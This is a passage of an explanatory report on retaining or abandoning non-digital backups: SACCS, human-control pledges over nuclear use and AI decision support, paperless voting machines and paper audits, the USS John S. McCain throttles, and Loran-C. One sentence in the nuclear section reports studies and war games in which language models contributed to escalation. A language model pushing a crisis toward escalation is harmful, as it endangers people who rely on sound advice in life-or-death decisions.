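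CI Fortify is voluntary. CISA has begun pilot assessments of individual operators, but its regional offices, which will do much of this work, have lost staff through layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. CISA has permission to hire 329 people across the agency and is giving the regional teams high priority. Crowell & Moring expects the guidance to influence regulators, insurers and courts after a serious incident. The firm sells advice on such disputes, but an operator that had ignored the guidance might well struggle to explain why it had no plan to disconnect.

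## Nuclear weapons command: old computers and human launch decisions

Until June 2019, one of the networks that carried launch orders to American nuclear forces ran on a 1970s computer with 8-inch floppy disks. The network had no internet address, and the officer in charge of it said its age kept it secure. Since 2022, most nuclear-armed states have promised that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however much AI their armed forces adopt. These choices are separate, because a state could replace every old computer in its command system and still keep that promise.

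### The floppy-disk network

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) sends emergency action messages, the orders that tell missile crews and bombers to act. It was one of several overlapping systems for sending them. It became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. It later ran for decades on an IBM Series/1, a computer introduced in 1976.

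In May 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the network in *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems*, a survey of outdated equipment. The report found that about 75% of federal spending on information technology went on operating and maintaining existing systems. Defence officials told the auditors that SACCS equipment was at the end of its useful life. Spare parts were hard to find because they were obsolete.

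The Pentagon gave two reasons for keeping the system. Spokeswoman Valerie Henderson wrote in an email quoted by WGBH that it remained in use because "in short, it still works". FedTech (2016) reported that the department also argued that the old technology kept the system isolated. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, made the second argument more strongly in October 2019. "It's the age that provides that security," he said in an interview reprinted by USAF CSDS (2019), an Air Force news digest. He added that nobody can hack something without an IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet.

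Henderson's explanation and the auditors' findings can both be true, because a machine can work well while becoming harder to repair. Technicians sometimes spent hours at a microscope replacing a copper wire on a circuit board. In a newer system, they would have thrown the board away. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would have needed years of training.

Rossi's explanation is less convincing. The protection he described came from the lack of a network connection, and engineers can isolate a new computer too. An attacker's usual tools probably wouldn't run on a Series/1, so its age may have helped a little. But Air Force programmers constantly updated the software and rewrote old code, so it was not as dated as the hardware. Rossi also acknowledged recent enhancements for speed or connectivity, which suggests that the Air Force did not consider isolation an absolute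 requirement.

### Why the old hardware was inertia

The Pentagon was already planning to get rid of the floppy disks when it defended them in 2016. It intended to replace the drives by the end of 2017 and the whole network, SACCS, in fiscal year 2020. The new solid-state storage arrived about 18 months late, and in October 2019 the Air Force was still looking for a replacement for SACCS. If the Pentagon had been keeping the disks as a safeguard, it would not have scheduled their removal, at least without explaining what would provide that protection instead.

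Keeping SACCS was also cheaper in the short term, since it cost $5.6 million to run in fiscal 2016, while the planned replacement would cost $60 million, or nearly eleven years of running costs. At Hinkley Point C, by contrast, the builder is paying extra for its hardwired backup. The floppy disks therefore stayed in use because of inertia, and they provided some security as a side effect.

The SACCS case also gives little support to Leveson's argument that nuclear command was safer because its designers kept software out of critical functions, since SACCS was digital throughout and the Air Force simply kept an old computer. Evidence for her argument has to come from other parts of nuclear command, where designers chose hardware or people over software.

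### The promise that humans will decide

The promise of human control is much closer to AI abstention, because governments made it explicitly and while the technology was available. They often describe it as keeping a human "in the loop". Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, this means a human operator must select and authorise each of a weapon's targets. A human "on the loop" can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements by different states.

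Britain promised in June 2022 to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It was thus reserving the right to use AI in those systems. A few weeks later, the United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in a paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Later statements differ in how much of the process they cover:

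| Date | Statement | What must stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US, British and French paper | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | US–China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 2024 | US defence law for fiscal 2025 | The actions that carry out the president's decision |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
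| May 2026 | US report to the NPT review conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use |

The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 brought China into a shared commitment but covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American report of 2026 again covers the information behind that decision. It promises a human in the loop "in all cases", which sounds stricter than the 2022 paper, but it drops the words "all actions critical to" the decision. A government could therefore argue that one person somewhere in the process is enough.

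In its report to the same conference, Russia promised that human involvement and judgement would "play a decisive role". India and Pakistan have made similar statements, which leaves Israel and North Korea as the only nuclear-armed states missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

In the United States, the promise has survived a change of president, since the Trump administration wrote the 2026 report. However, the 2023 draft of a broader American declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, and the published version omits it, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

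### What the promise leaves open to AI

A simplified account of an American launch under attack has five steps:

1. Satellites and radars detect a possible missile launch, and analysts judge whether it is real.
2. Military staff work out what is under attack and prepare options, including targets.
3. The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
4. A communications network carries the order to the forces.
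5. Crews carry it out.

All the statements in the table reserve the third step for humans. The American law also requires human action in carrying out the order. None of them bans AI from warning, analysis, planning or communications. An AI model could pick out a suspected launch from satellite data, estimate where the missiles will land, draft the president's options and choose the best route for the message.

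The 2022 paper comes closest to restricting this work, because warning and analysis inform the decision. But its commitment is to human "control and involvement" in these actions, and an analyst who reviews a model's output is involved. It also covers only "critical" actions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states have not defined which actions must remain under human oversight.

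Armed forces are interested in AI for these supporting tasks. Su and colleagues list early warning, targeting and decision support as the main existing and potential uses. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helped to interpret vast streams of data. The remark, which Kimball quotes, shows that a promise about the launch decision has not kept AI out of the organisation that would carry out a launch, though it is unclear from the remark how much of that data work is nuclear.

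### Why the United States and Russia opposed resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as resolution 80/23, goes further than the national promises. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It does not prohibit AI in any part of these systems.

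The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

The American objection appears in *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered for itself, Britain and the United States. The three said the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their own promise of human control. The resolution encourages the use of AI to verify disarmament, but it does not mention benefits for warning or command, which RSIS takes to be the ones the three governments had in mind. On this reading, they accept human control of the decision but want to keep their freedom to use AI in the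 work that leads up to it.

The United States also warned that autumn against "a global governance regime" for AI, but it was objecting to a separate resolution on military AI in general (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The same concern may have influenced its vote on the nuclear resolution, though the American delegation did not give it as a reason.

Russia argued that the General Assembly should not take up the subject before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves, according to RSIS. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia had called human control "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because such terms have no clear legal definition. In 2025, it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted a substantive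 discussion of military AI in "relevant international fora".

The complaint about definitions is fair. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution, also said the text neglected what human control requires in the nuclear field, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Russia's argument about timing is weaker, because the major nuclear powers are not holding the discussions it wants to come first.

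Voting in favour would have committed these states to little in practice. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico, which proposed it, stressed that it created no new mechanism or process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt complained that the sponsors had weakened the text to seek agreement and that the nuclear powers had rejected it anyway. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That would explain why a state can promise human control and still vote against a demand for it, because it prefers to decide for itself what the promise means.

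### Whether a human fed by AI analysis is a real barrier

Kimball calls the promise necessary but insufficient. A president who must decide within minutes will rely on the warning system's reports and the options staff present. If AI produces both, its output may largely determine a decision that is formally the president's. Su and colleagues describe the danger as automation bias, in which people gradually stop questioning a machine's suggestions and mistake them for their own judgement. Advisory AI in civil control rooms raises the same problem, though usually with lower stakes and more time to decide.

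How well a human guards against false alarms depends on how independently they judge them, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm once every ten years. If the officer on duty checks each alarm against other evidence and wrongly accepts only one in 100, a false alarm would get past the officer about once in 1,000 years. If the officer has learned to trust the system and accepts half of its alarms, one would get through about every 20 years. Both arrangements would satisfy the promise to keep a human in the loop.

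An independent check helped a Soviet officer recognise the best-known false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm to be false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than the handful of missiles on his screen, and ground radar had not confirmed the satellite warning. A model that merged satellite and radar data into a single confident assessment might have hidden this disagreement from him. John Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that combining sources in this way may give leaders false confidence.

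Developers of learned models also have almost no real examples for training or testing, because there have been very few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues add that language models have contributed to escalation in several studies and war games. The main study they cite dates from 2024, so it is a poor guide to how current models behave. The shortage of real examples still affects newer models, because simulated crises can only reproduce what their designers thought of.

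A good reply to this objection is that a promise never to let a machine launch on its own removes the worst possibility, even if it leaves others. Without AI, leaders would also still depend on automated warning, as they have for decades, and the system that failed in 1983 did not use AI. Better analysis could catch a false alarm that older software would pass on. AI might also give leaders more time to think by processing data faster, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

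Leaders might not get that time, because armed forces could use the extra speed to respond sooner. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. In that time, a human can do little more than accept or reject what a machine reports. The promise of extra time is more useful to a state whose forces can survive an attack, because its leaders can wait before responding.

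The reply is therefore a reason to keep the promise, but not to rely on it alone. Kimball proposes physically disconnecting warning algorithms from launch authority and keeping AI out of the selection of nuclear targets. The first measure would stop a faulty program from triggering a launch directly, but it would not stop a president from ordering one because the same program had reported an attack. The second would extend the restriction on AI beyond the launch decision to part of the planning.

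Protecting the president from bad information requires a second source. American policy for launching under attack already relies on warnings from several independent sensors. The warnings are no longer independent if one model interprets them all, much as a shared transmitter can give two separate reactor protection systems the same false reading. A stricter form of AI abstention would keep at least one warning channel, with its own analysts, free of learned models, which none of the statements in the table requires.

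### No definitions and no verification

According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions or limits for the use of AI in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not actively discussing how to implement or enforce human control. Each government can therefore interpret its own promise of human control, and change that interpretation without announcing it.

Checking such a promise would be unusually difficult. A country can count another's missile launchers from satellites, but it can't see which software analysts use inside a command centre. An inspector who was allowed in might find a person at every required point and still not know how often that person overrules the machine. States also keep these systems secret because details that reassure a rival could help it to attack them. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls for independent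 audits and regular reports by military officials. Reports would make a later change of policy easier to notice, but outsiders could not confirm them without access to the systems.

The promise still meets most of the test for deliberate non-adoption. Governments made it themselves, and they were clearly concerned about responsibility and accidental war. It is harder to tell what they sacrificed, because none of the statements names a system that a state gave up or a capability that it went without. A commitment that requires little sacrifice now could come under pressure if a rival's AI appeared to offer a real military advantage.

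Diplomats have made little progress on filling the gaps. The 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. UN members held their first meeting on military AI in Geneva in June (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*), but Kimball found the discussions inconclusive. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the parties' conference (95.5 WSB, 2026, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

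## Voting machines and warship controls: going back after going digital

As far as public statements show, no government has had to take a system out of service to keep its promise about nuclear weapons. American election officials and the US Navy faced a more expensive decision, because they had already installed the digital equipment they came to distrust. Many states scrapped voting machines that stored votes only in computer memory and went back to paper ballots. The Navy decided to put physical throttles back on destroyers whose crews had set engine power on a touchscreen. Both still use computers. Scanners count most American ballots, and the new throttles work through software.

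### How paperless voting spread

After the 2000 presidential election, Florida officials argued for weeks over punch cards that voters had not punched cleanly. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states more than $3 billion, partly to replace punch-card and lever machines. The Act also required every polling place to have a machine that voters with disabilities could use unaided. Many counties met both aims by buying direct-recording electronic machines, on which voters touch a screen and the computer stores their votes. Most early models printed nothing for the voter to check. By 2006, more than a third of registered voters lived in places that used direct-recording machines.

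A recount on a paperless voting machine only repeats what is in its memory. In November 2006 a congressional race in Florida ended with a margin of 369 votes, while about 18,000 ballots from Sarasota County's touchscreens showed no vote in that race. Investigators found no fault in the machines, and the most likely explanation is a confusing screen layout. But without paper ballots, nobody could check what the voters had marked. The following spring, Florida's legislature voted to replace most of the state's touchscreens with paper ballots and scanners.

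### What the security studies found

Computer scientists had been warning about these machines since 2003, when the source code of a model made by Diebold turned up on the internet. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004), Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues showed that a voter could vote repeatedly by forging the smartcard that activated the machine. The programmers had also written a single encryption key into the code, so anyone who learned it could use it against other machines. Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that the analysis ignored the procedures poll workers follow.

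Three researchers at Princeton then obtained an actual Diebold machine. They reported in 2006 that someone alone with it for about a minute could install a program that moved votes between candidates and altered the machine's logs to match. The program could also spread to other machines through the memory cards that officials used to load ballots and collect results.

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned a review of the state's voting systems, and the reviewers got past the security of all three systems they attacked. Bowen withdrew approval and then restored it with strict conditions. Polling places using equipment from two of the manufacturers could generally keep only one direct-recording machine each, mainly for voters with disabilities.

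None of these researchers found that anyone had altered votes in a real election, and they had time and access that an attacker at a polling station would lack. These would be stronger reasons to trust the machines if there had been independent evidence of the votes cast. The Princeton program would have altered the total and the log to agree, so the absence of detected fraud in past elections could not show that none had occurred.

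### Who ordered the return to paper, and who paid

State legislatures and election boards decided to stop using paperless voting machines, though in Georgia the decision came partly from a court. Virginia's election board withdrew approval for the state's last paperless machines in September 2017, two months before an election for governor. Georgia's officials defended their paperless machines against a lawsuit by voters and campaigners. The state's legislature voted in early 2019 to buy replacements, and that August a federal judge barred Georgia from using the old machines after the end of the year.

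Manufacturers resisted, and so did many local officials, who had recently bought the machines and liked having no ballots to print or store. Some disability organisations also opposed early proposals for a paper record, for a stronger reason than inconvenience. A blind voter could use a touchscreen with audio in private but could not check a printout. Most states responded by providing ballot-marking devices, which let a voter choose on a screen or by audio and then print a paper ballot.

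Federal money paid for many of the paperless machines and later helped replace them. Benjamin Hovland of the US Election Assistance Commission, which distributes federal election security grants, told a House committee that states had used them since 2018 to replace paperless systems. State and local governments paid much of the rest. Paper systems still require spending on computers, because scanners and ballot-marking devices age too. Hovland cited a conservative estimate of $2.7 billion to replace voting equipment across the country as it nears the end of its recommended life.

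### How many votes now have a paper record

In 2016, 28% of registered voters lived in places that used only direct-recording machines, and 47% in places that used only scanned paper ballots, according to Pew Research Center. Some of the direct-recording machines had printers, so the share of votes without a paper record was lower. In a passage reproduced by Election Law Blog, the Brennan Center, a policy institute, estimated that 82% of votes had a paper record in 2016 and 93% in 2020, and attributed the rise largely to new equipment. More people also voted by mail in 2020, which created a paper record even where the local machines had no printer.

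Mail voting probably also explains why The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gave a higher paperless figure for 2020, 12%. The newspaper counted voters by the main equipment in their area, but some of them voted by mail.

The latest national figure is 96%, from the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026). It is a forecast for the 2026 elections, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's version of the same findings. The remaining 4% may be too high. Sherman (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that only Louisiana, with less than 1.5% of the country's population, still had machines without a paper trail that voters could check. The two counts probably use different dates or definitions.

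The use of hand-marked ballots has not grown since 2020, when they were the main method for about 70% of voters. The 2026 forecast is 69%. Ballot-marking devices rose from 2% in 2018 to 18% in 2020 and 27% in the 2026 forecast, so they account for nearly all of the recent decline in paperless voting. Many voters have therefore moved from a paperless touchscreen to one that prints a ballot.

### Germany and the Netherlands

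Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reached its decision without evidence of a failure. About two million Germans had voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 parliamentary election. Two voters, the physicist Ulrich Wiesner and his father Joachim, a political scientist, challenged the result.

On 3 March 2009 the court ruled that using these machines had been unconstitutional. It held that elections must be public, so ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting without expert knowledge. Neither official testing of a sample machine nor a certificate from specialists could replace that check. The court let the election result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had miscounted. It also left the legislature free to allow electronic voting if voters could verify the result in another way, such as with a paper record. Germany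 has since voted on paper.

The German court's reasoning differs from the nuclear engineers' argument. A reactor's owner could in principle satisfy a regulator with better evidence that the software is reliable, but such evidence would not have satisfied the court if only experts could assess it.

The Dutch gave up the same company's machines after a public demonstration. By 2006, around nine in ten voters used Nedap machines. The supplier of the election software had insisted that the machines were dedicated devices, and said he would like to see one play chess. A campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp bought some, replaced their program chips and made one play chess on television. The group also wrote a program that falsified results, and showed that a radio receiver several metres away could pick up signals revealing a voter's choice.

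In 2007, a government commission recommended that every vote be recorded on paper, and the government withdrew approval for the machines. It considered a system of ballot printers and electronic counters but abandoned the idea in 2008, and voters went back to filling in ballots with a red pencil. Adding a printer to the old machines would not have been enough, because they would still have emitted radio signals that could reveal how someone voted.

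### Software independence

In 2006, Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST made the case for paper precise. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election's outcome.

A paperless voting machine is not software-independent, because a faulty program can change both the result and the only evidence of it. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner meet the requirement, because people can count the paper themselves even if the scanner's program is full of errors. Rivest and Wack also defined a stronger version, in which officials can correct a detected error without holding the election again. Paper ballots meet this version too if officials have kept them safe. In 2021 the Election Assistance Commission made software independence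 a requirement of its voluntary national standard for voting systems.

The definition avoids the need to prove that software almost never fails. An election official has to show only that a serious miscount would be detected, not that a scanner miscounts less than once in 10,000 elections. This works because officials have days or weeks to check a result before they certify it. A reactor's protection system has to act within seconds, which leaves no time for such a check.

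### How an audit of paper ballots works

Paper provides this protection only if somebody checks it. A risk-limiting audit determines how many ballots officials examine. Its risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count, which corrects the error.

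In the most efficient type, a ballot-comparison audit, the scanner records how it read each ballot, and officials store the ballots so that they can match each record to its ballot. They lock the records before the audit begins. Then they draw ballots at random, often using dice rolled in public to start the selection, and compare each drawn ballot with its record by eye.

Suppose that a million people voted, and the scanners reported 510,000 votes for Adams and 490,000 for Baker. The margin is 20,000 votes, or 2%. Changing one Baker vote into an Adams vote shifts the margin by two, so if Baker really won or tied, the scanners must have misread at least 10,000 ballots. That is 1% of the total. Each random draw therefore has at least a 1% chance of finding a misread ballot, and the formula that gave 30,000 tests for reactor software applies here with *p* = 0.01:

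*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 299

If 299 ballots all match their records, a wrong result would have had less than a 5% chance of escaping notice. In practice people expect to find the odd stray mark, so auditors use a method that can absorb a few discrepancies. Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark set it out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012). It multiplies the sample by a small safety factor, commonly 1.03905:

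*n* = 2 × 1.03905 × ln(1 / 0.05) / 0.02 ≈ 312

A discrepancy in the winner's favour makes the audit longer. If one electronic record shows a vote for Adams, the winner, but the paper ballot is blank, the auditors need to check about 380 ballots in total. If the paper shows a vote for Baker, they need to check about 650. With enough discrepancies, they count every ballot.

The sample size depends on the margin and hardly at all on the number of voters, so 312 ballots would be enough for a city or a large state. At a margin of 0.2%, the figure rises to about 3,100. Officials whose scanners can't match records to individual ballots have to work from the paper alone, as in an opinion poll, and would need about 15,000 ballots on average at a 2% margin.

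According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 49 states conduct some form of audit after an election. Many of these are not risk-limiting. Some states recount a fixed share of ballots or precincts, which may be far more than needed in a landslide and too little in a close race.

Even a perfect audit can only confirm what is on the paper. This is the main weakness of ballot-marking devices, because a faulty or hacked device could print a choice the voter did not make. To test whether voters would notice, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a mock election and altered one choice on every printed ballot (*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, 2020). Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Reminders and written lists of choices raised the detection rate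 considerably. Voters who can use a pen can avoid the problem by marking their ballots by hand, and giving them a ballot-marking device puts software back into a step that does not need it.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The Navy's reversal followed a fatal accident. Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the engines at once, and ordered a second sailor to take over the throttles at the neighbouring console. While transferring the throttles between the two touchscreen consoles, a sailor unintentionally transferred the steering as well, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reproduced by PassageMaker.

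Steering was available throughout at another console, as the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains, but the helmsman believed it had failed. The crew then tried to slow down, but the screen was controlling the two propeller shafts separately, and at first only the port shaft slowed. The uneven thrust helped swing the ship to port. Sailors at an emergency steering station in the stern briefly added more port rudder, and the destroyer crossed the tanker's bow.

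Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* puts the damage at over $100 million. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* gives a later estimate of more than $223 million and notes that the ship did not return to operations until June 2020.

No part of the steering or propulsion machinery had broken. The NTSB mainly blamed poor oversight by the Navy, which had left the crew with too little training and poor procedures. The Navy's 2017 report also stressed training. Several sailors on watch lacked basic knowledge of how to transfer control, and some had recently come from a ship with significantly different steering controls, according to Connecticut Public (2017).

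The NTSB concluded that the touchscreen's design had made the crew's errors more likely. It explained that physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback" (quoted in Task & Purpose). With two levers side by side, a sailor can see and feel that one is further forward than the other. On the McCain's screen, the crew had to read the same information from a pair of numbers and graphics while under pressure.

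The crew had put the steering into "backup manual mode" because it felt more direct, according to Naval Technology. That mode removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident and let any of several stations take control. The NTSB therefore recommended that destroyers with this equipment use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, so its investigation was not a general case against computers. Even the "manual" mode was digital, since the sailors were still pressing a screen.

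### The return of physical throttles

The Navy initially stuck with the system. On 2 September 2017, less than two weeks after the collision, it announced plans to buy up to 60 more integrated bridge systems for this class of destroyer, according to SAM Daily (2017), a listing of government contracts.

The Navy's engineers decided to return to physical throttles after surveying crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was in charge of the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, described the responses as "really eye-opening" in August 2019. The most common request was "just give us the throttles that we can use". USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes him admitting that the Navy had made the controls "overly complex". No Navy specification had covered bridge design, so shipbuilders had been largely free to add touchscreens without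 having to show that they were better than levers.

The Navy planned to fit physical throttles to every destroyer of the class that had the touchscreen system, starting in the summer of 2020. Galinis expected the throttles to come almost as a kit that workers could install during a short maintenance period. In May 2020 the Navy awarded Northrop Grumman $27.4 million for bridge systems, throttle kits and engineering work (Army Recognition, *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems*, 2020). The contract, which did not cover the whole class, was worth about an eighth of the higher estimate of the damage to the McCain.

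Installation has taken much longer than Galinis's description suggests, partly because the ships were not alike. In January 2022 the programme manager, Captain Scott Larson, said his office had found nine variants of ship control on this class alone and 18 across the surface fleet, Defense Daily reported. Each variant can require its own software changes, tests and training. The Navy had adopted requirements for standard bridges in March 2020 (Larson 2022, slides). It set up an office to carry them out in December 2021, according to NAVSEA's *Bridge Integration and Targeted HM&E Systems (PMS 443)*.

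Crews were still preparing for the new throttles in 2023. Two Navy articles, both titled *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023; Ell, 2023), describe sessions in Philadelphia for sailors from the Mitscher, the Mahan and the Gonzalez. A later article (Sullivan, 2023) covers the Fitzgerald, which had its own fatal collision in 2017 and was not due to get its new bridge system until 2024.

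The refit was apparently unfinished in 2026. According to HigherGov's *Surface Combatant HM&E*, the Navy's budget request for that fiscal year still included adding physical throttles, as part of a $62 million line that also pays for much other work. The Navy has not published a count of converted ships.

Meanwhile, the Navy has been replacing the software behind the controls. In 2025 the Delbert D. Black became the first destroyer of its class to receive steering and propulsion software that the government owns and maintains (Ell, 2025). A throttle lever works through software of this kind, so a software fault could still affect the engines. The Navy has reversed its choice of how sailors give commands, but it has not returned to hardwired control. A similar change to a voting machine would replace the touchscreen with buttons and still store the votes in memory.

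### What made it possible to go back

Each reversal began with a weakness that people outside the engineering team could understand. The Navy's became clear after ten deaths, and Florida's after an election result that nobody could explain. The Dutch group demonstrated the weakness of voting machines using only a chess game and a radio receiver. The German court objected to the machines on principle, without requiring evidence of a miscount.

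Governments also had an affordable replacement ready. In 2016, nearly half of American voters already lived in places that used only scanned paper ballots, so manufacturers still made the scanners and officials knew how to run a paper election. Sailors still knew how to use levers. Going back would have been much harder if the old equipment and skills had disappeared, as some of the backups to satellite navigation and digital telephony did.

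Finally, somebody had the power to order the change. Virginia's board could withdraw its approval of the machines, and the Navy owned its ships. Louisiana has had the same evidence and the same products to choose from, but Sherman reports that political infighting and complaints from bidders have delayed its replacement machines for years. President Trump promised to require paper ballots nationwide but had not done so by January 2026. American presidents have little direct power over voting equipment because the Constitution leaves running elections to the states and Congress.

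## Loran-C and copper telephone lines: backups that were given up

Paper ballots came back into use, but the owners of two other backups stopped supporting them. Studying only the backups that survived would make such arrangements look more durable than they are. In 2010 the United States shut down Loran-C, a radio navigation network that worked without satellites. Britain has been closing its copper telephone network, which works without mains electricity in the home. Each began as the main system and became a backup only when a newer system replaced it in that role, so at first inertia kept it in service.

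### How Loran-C worked without satellites

Loran-C dates from 1957. Ground stations sent low-frequency radio pulses on a fixed schedule, and a receiver on a ship or aircraft measured the small differences in their arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If a pulse from station A arrived 100 microseconds before one from station B, after allowing for the schedule, the ship was about 30 kilometres closer to A. All the points with that difference in distance form a curve on the chart. A third station gave a second curve, and the ship was where the two crossed. Atomic clocks kept the stations on schedule, so a receiver at a known location could also use the pulses to tell the time.

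GPS receivers time radio signals too, but the satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals are so weak on the ground that a small jammer can drown them out. Loran signals were much stronger and used a different frequency and separate transmitters. The two systems therefore had the kind of diversity that nuclear engineers look for. Loran-C's main drawback was that it was accurate only to about a quarter of a nautical mile.

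An upgraded version, eLoran (enhanced Loran), synchronises all the stations and broadcasts local corrections. *Independent Assessment Team (IAT) Summary of Initial Findings on eLoran* (Parkinson, Doherty and colleagues, 2009) reported that 95% of test positions in Boston Harbor were accurate to within 16.4 metres. The upgrade could also provide time accurate to within 50 nanoseconds to users such as mobile-phone networks, which otherwise get it from GPS.

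### The advice to keep it

In 2006 the US Department of Transportation asked a team of experts whether the country still needed Loran. Bradford Parkinson, who had led the original GPS programme, chaired the team. That December it unanimously recommended finishing the eLoran upgrade and keeping the system for 20 years as the national backup to GPS.

Government agencies had told the team that they already had backups: radio beacons for aircraft, buoys and harbour pilots for ships, and local clocks for phone networks. The team replied that each served only one group. The local clocks could replace GPS for a few seconds to a few hours, and often performed poorly.

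Soon after the team reported, Navy technicians in San Diego accidentally jammed GPS around the city for about three hours with a test signal. Two mobile-phone base stations shut down, at least 150 others worked less well, and emergency workers lost a pager network. The system that ships use to see one another's positions also failed. Analysts took about 36 hours to estimate the signal's source, and they placed it on the wrong side of the bay. The incident caused no accidents.

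The team collected these cost estimates:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Finish upgrading the existing stations | $83 million |
| Add four transmitters | $60 million |
| Carry out postponed repairs | $289 million |
| Run the system with existing staff | $37 million a year |
| Run the system with fewer staff | $20 million a year |
| Close and dismantle the existing system | $146 million |

Parkinson and colleagues argued that eLoran was effectively free, because the $143 million needed to complete it was slightly less than the cost of dismantling Loran-C. That comparison omits repairs and running costs. With both included, and with fewer staff, eLoran would cost about $830 million over 20 years. The team thought such totals were pessimistic, because moving two remote Alaskan stations might avoid the largest repairs.

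### The 2010 shutdown

The government at first took the advice, and the Department of Homeland Security announced in February 2008 that eLoran would be the national backup. The next administration, which had pledged to eliminate unnecessary programmes, chose to close Loran-C. Congress allowed this on two conditions, set out in the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010). The Coast Guard had to certify that closure would not harm safety at sea, and Homeland Security had to certify that the government did not need Loran-C's infrastructure as a backup to GPS. Both did so, and most of the 24 stations stopped transmitting on 8 February 2010. Five kept transmitting for a time because of agreements with Canada and Russia, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Termination of the Loran-C Signal*.

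The case for closure was reasonable. The Coast Guard said that the armed forces and the transport sector no longer needed Loran-C and that few people used it. Parkinson's team had found much the same. Manufacturers had switched to GPS by the early 1990s, and even second-hand Loran-C receivers were almost impossible to find. eLoran receivers existed only as prototypes. The government would have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to broadcast a signal that hardly anyone could yet receive.

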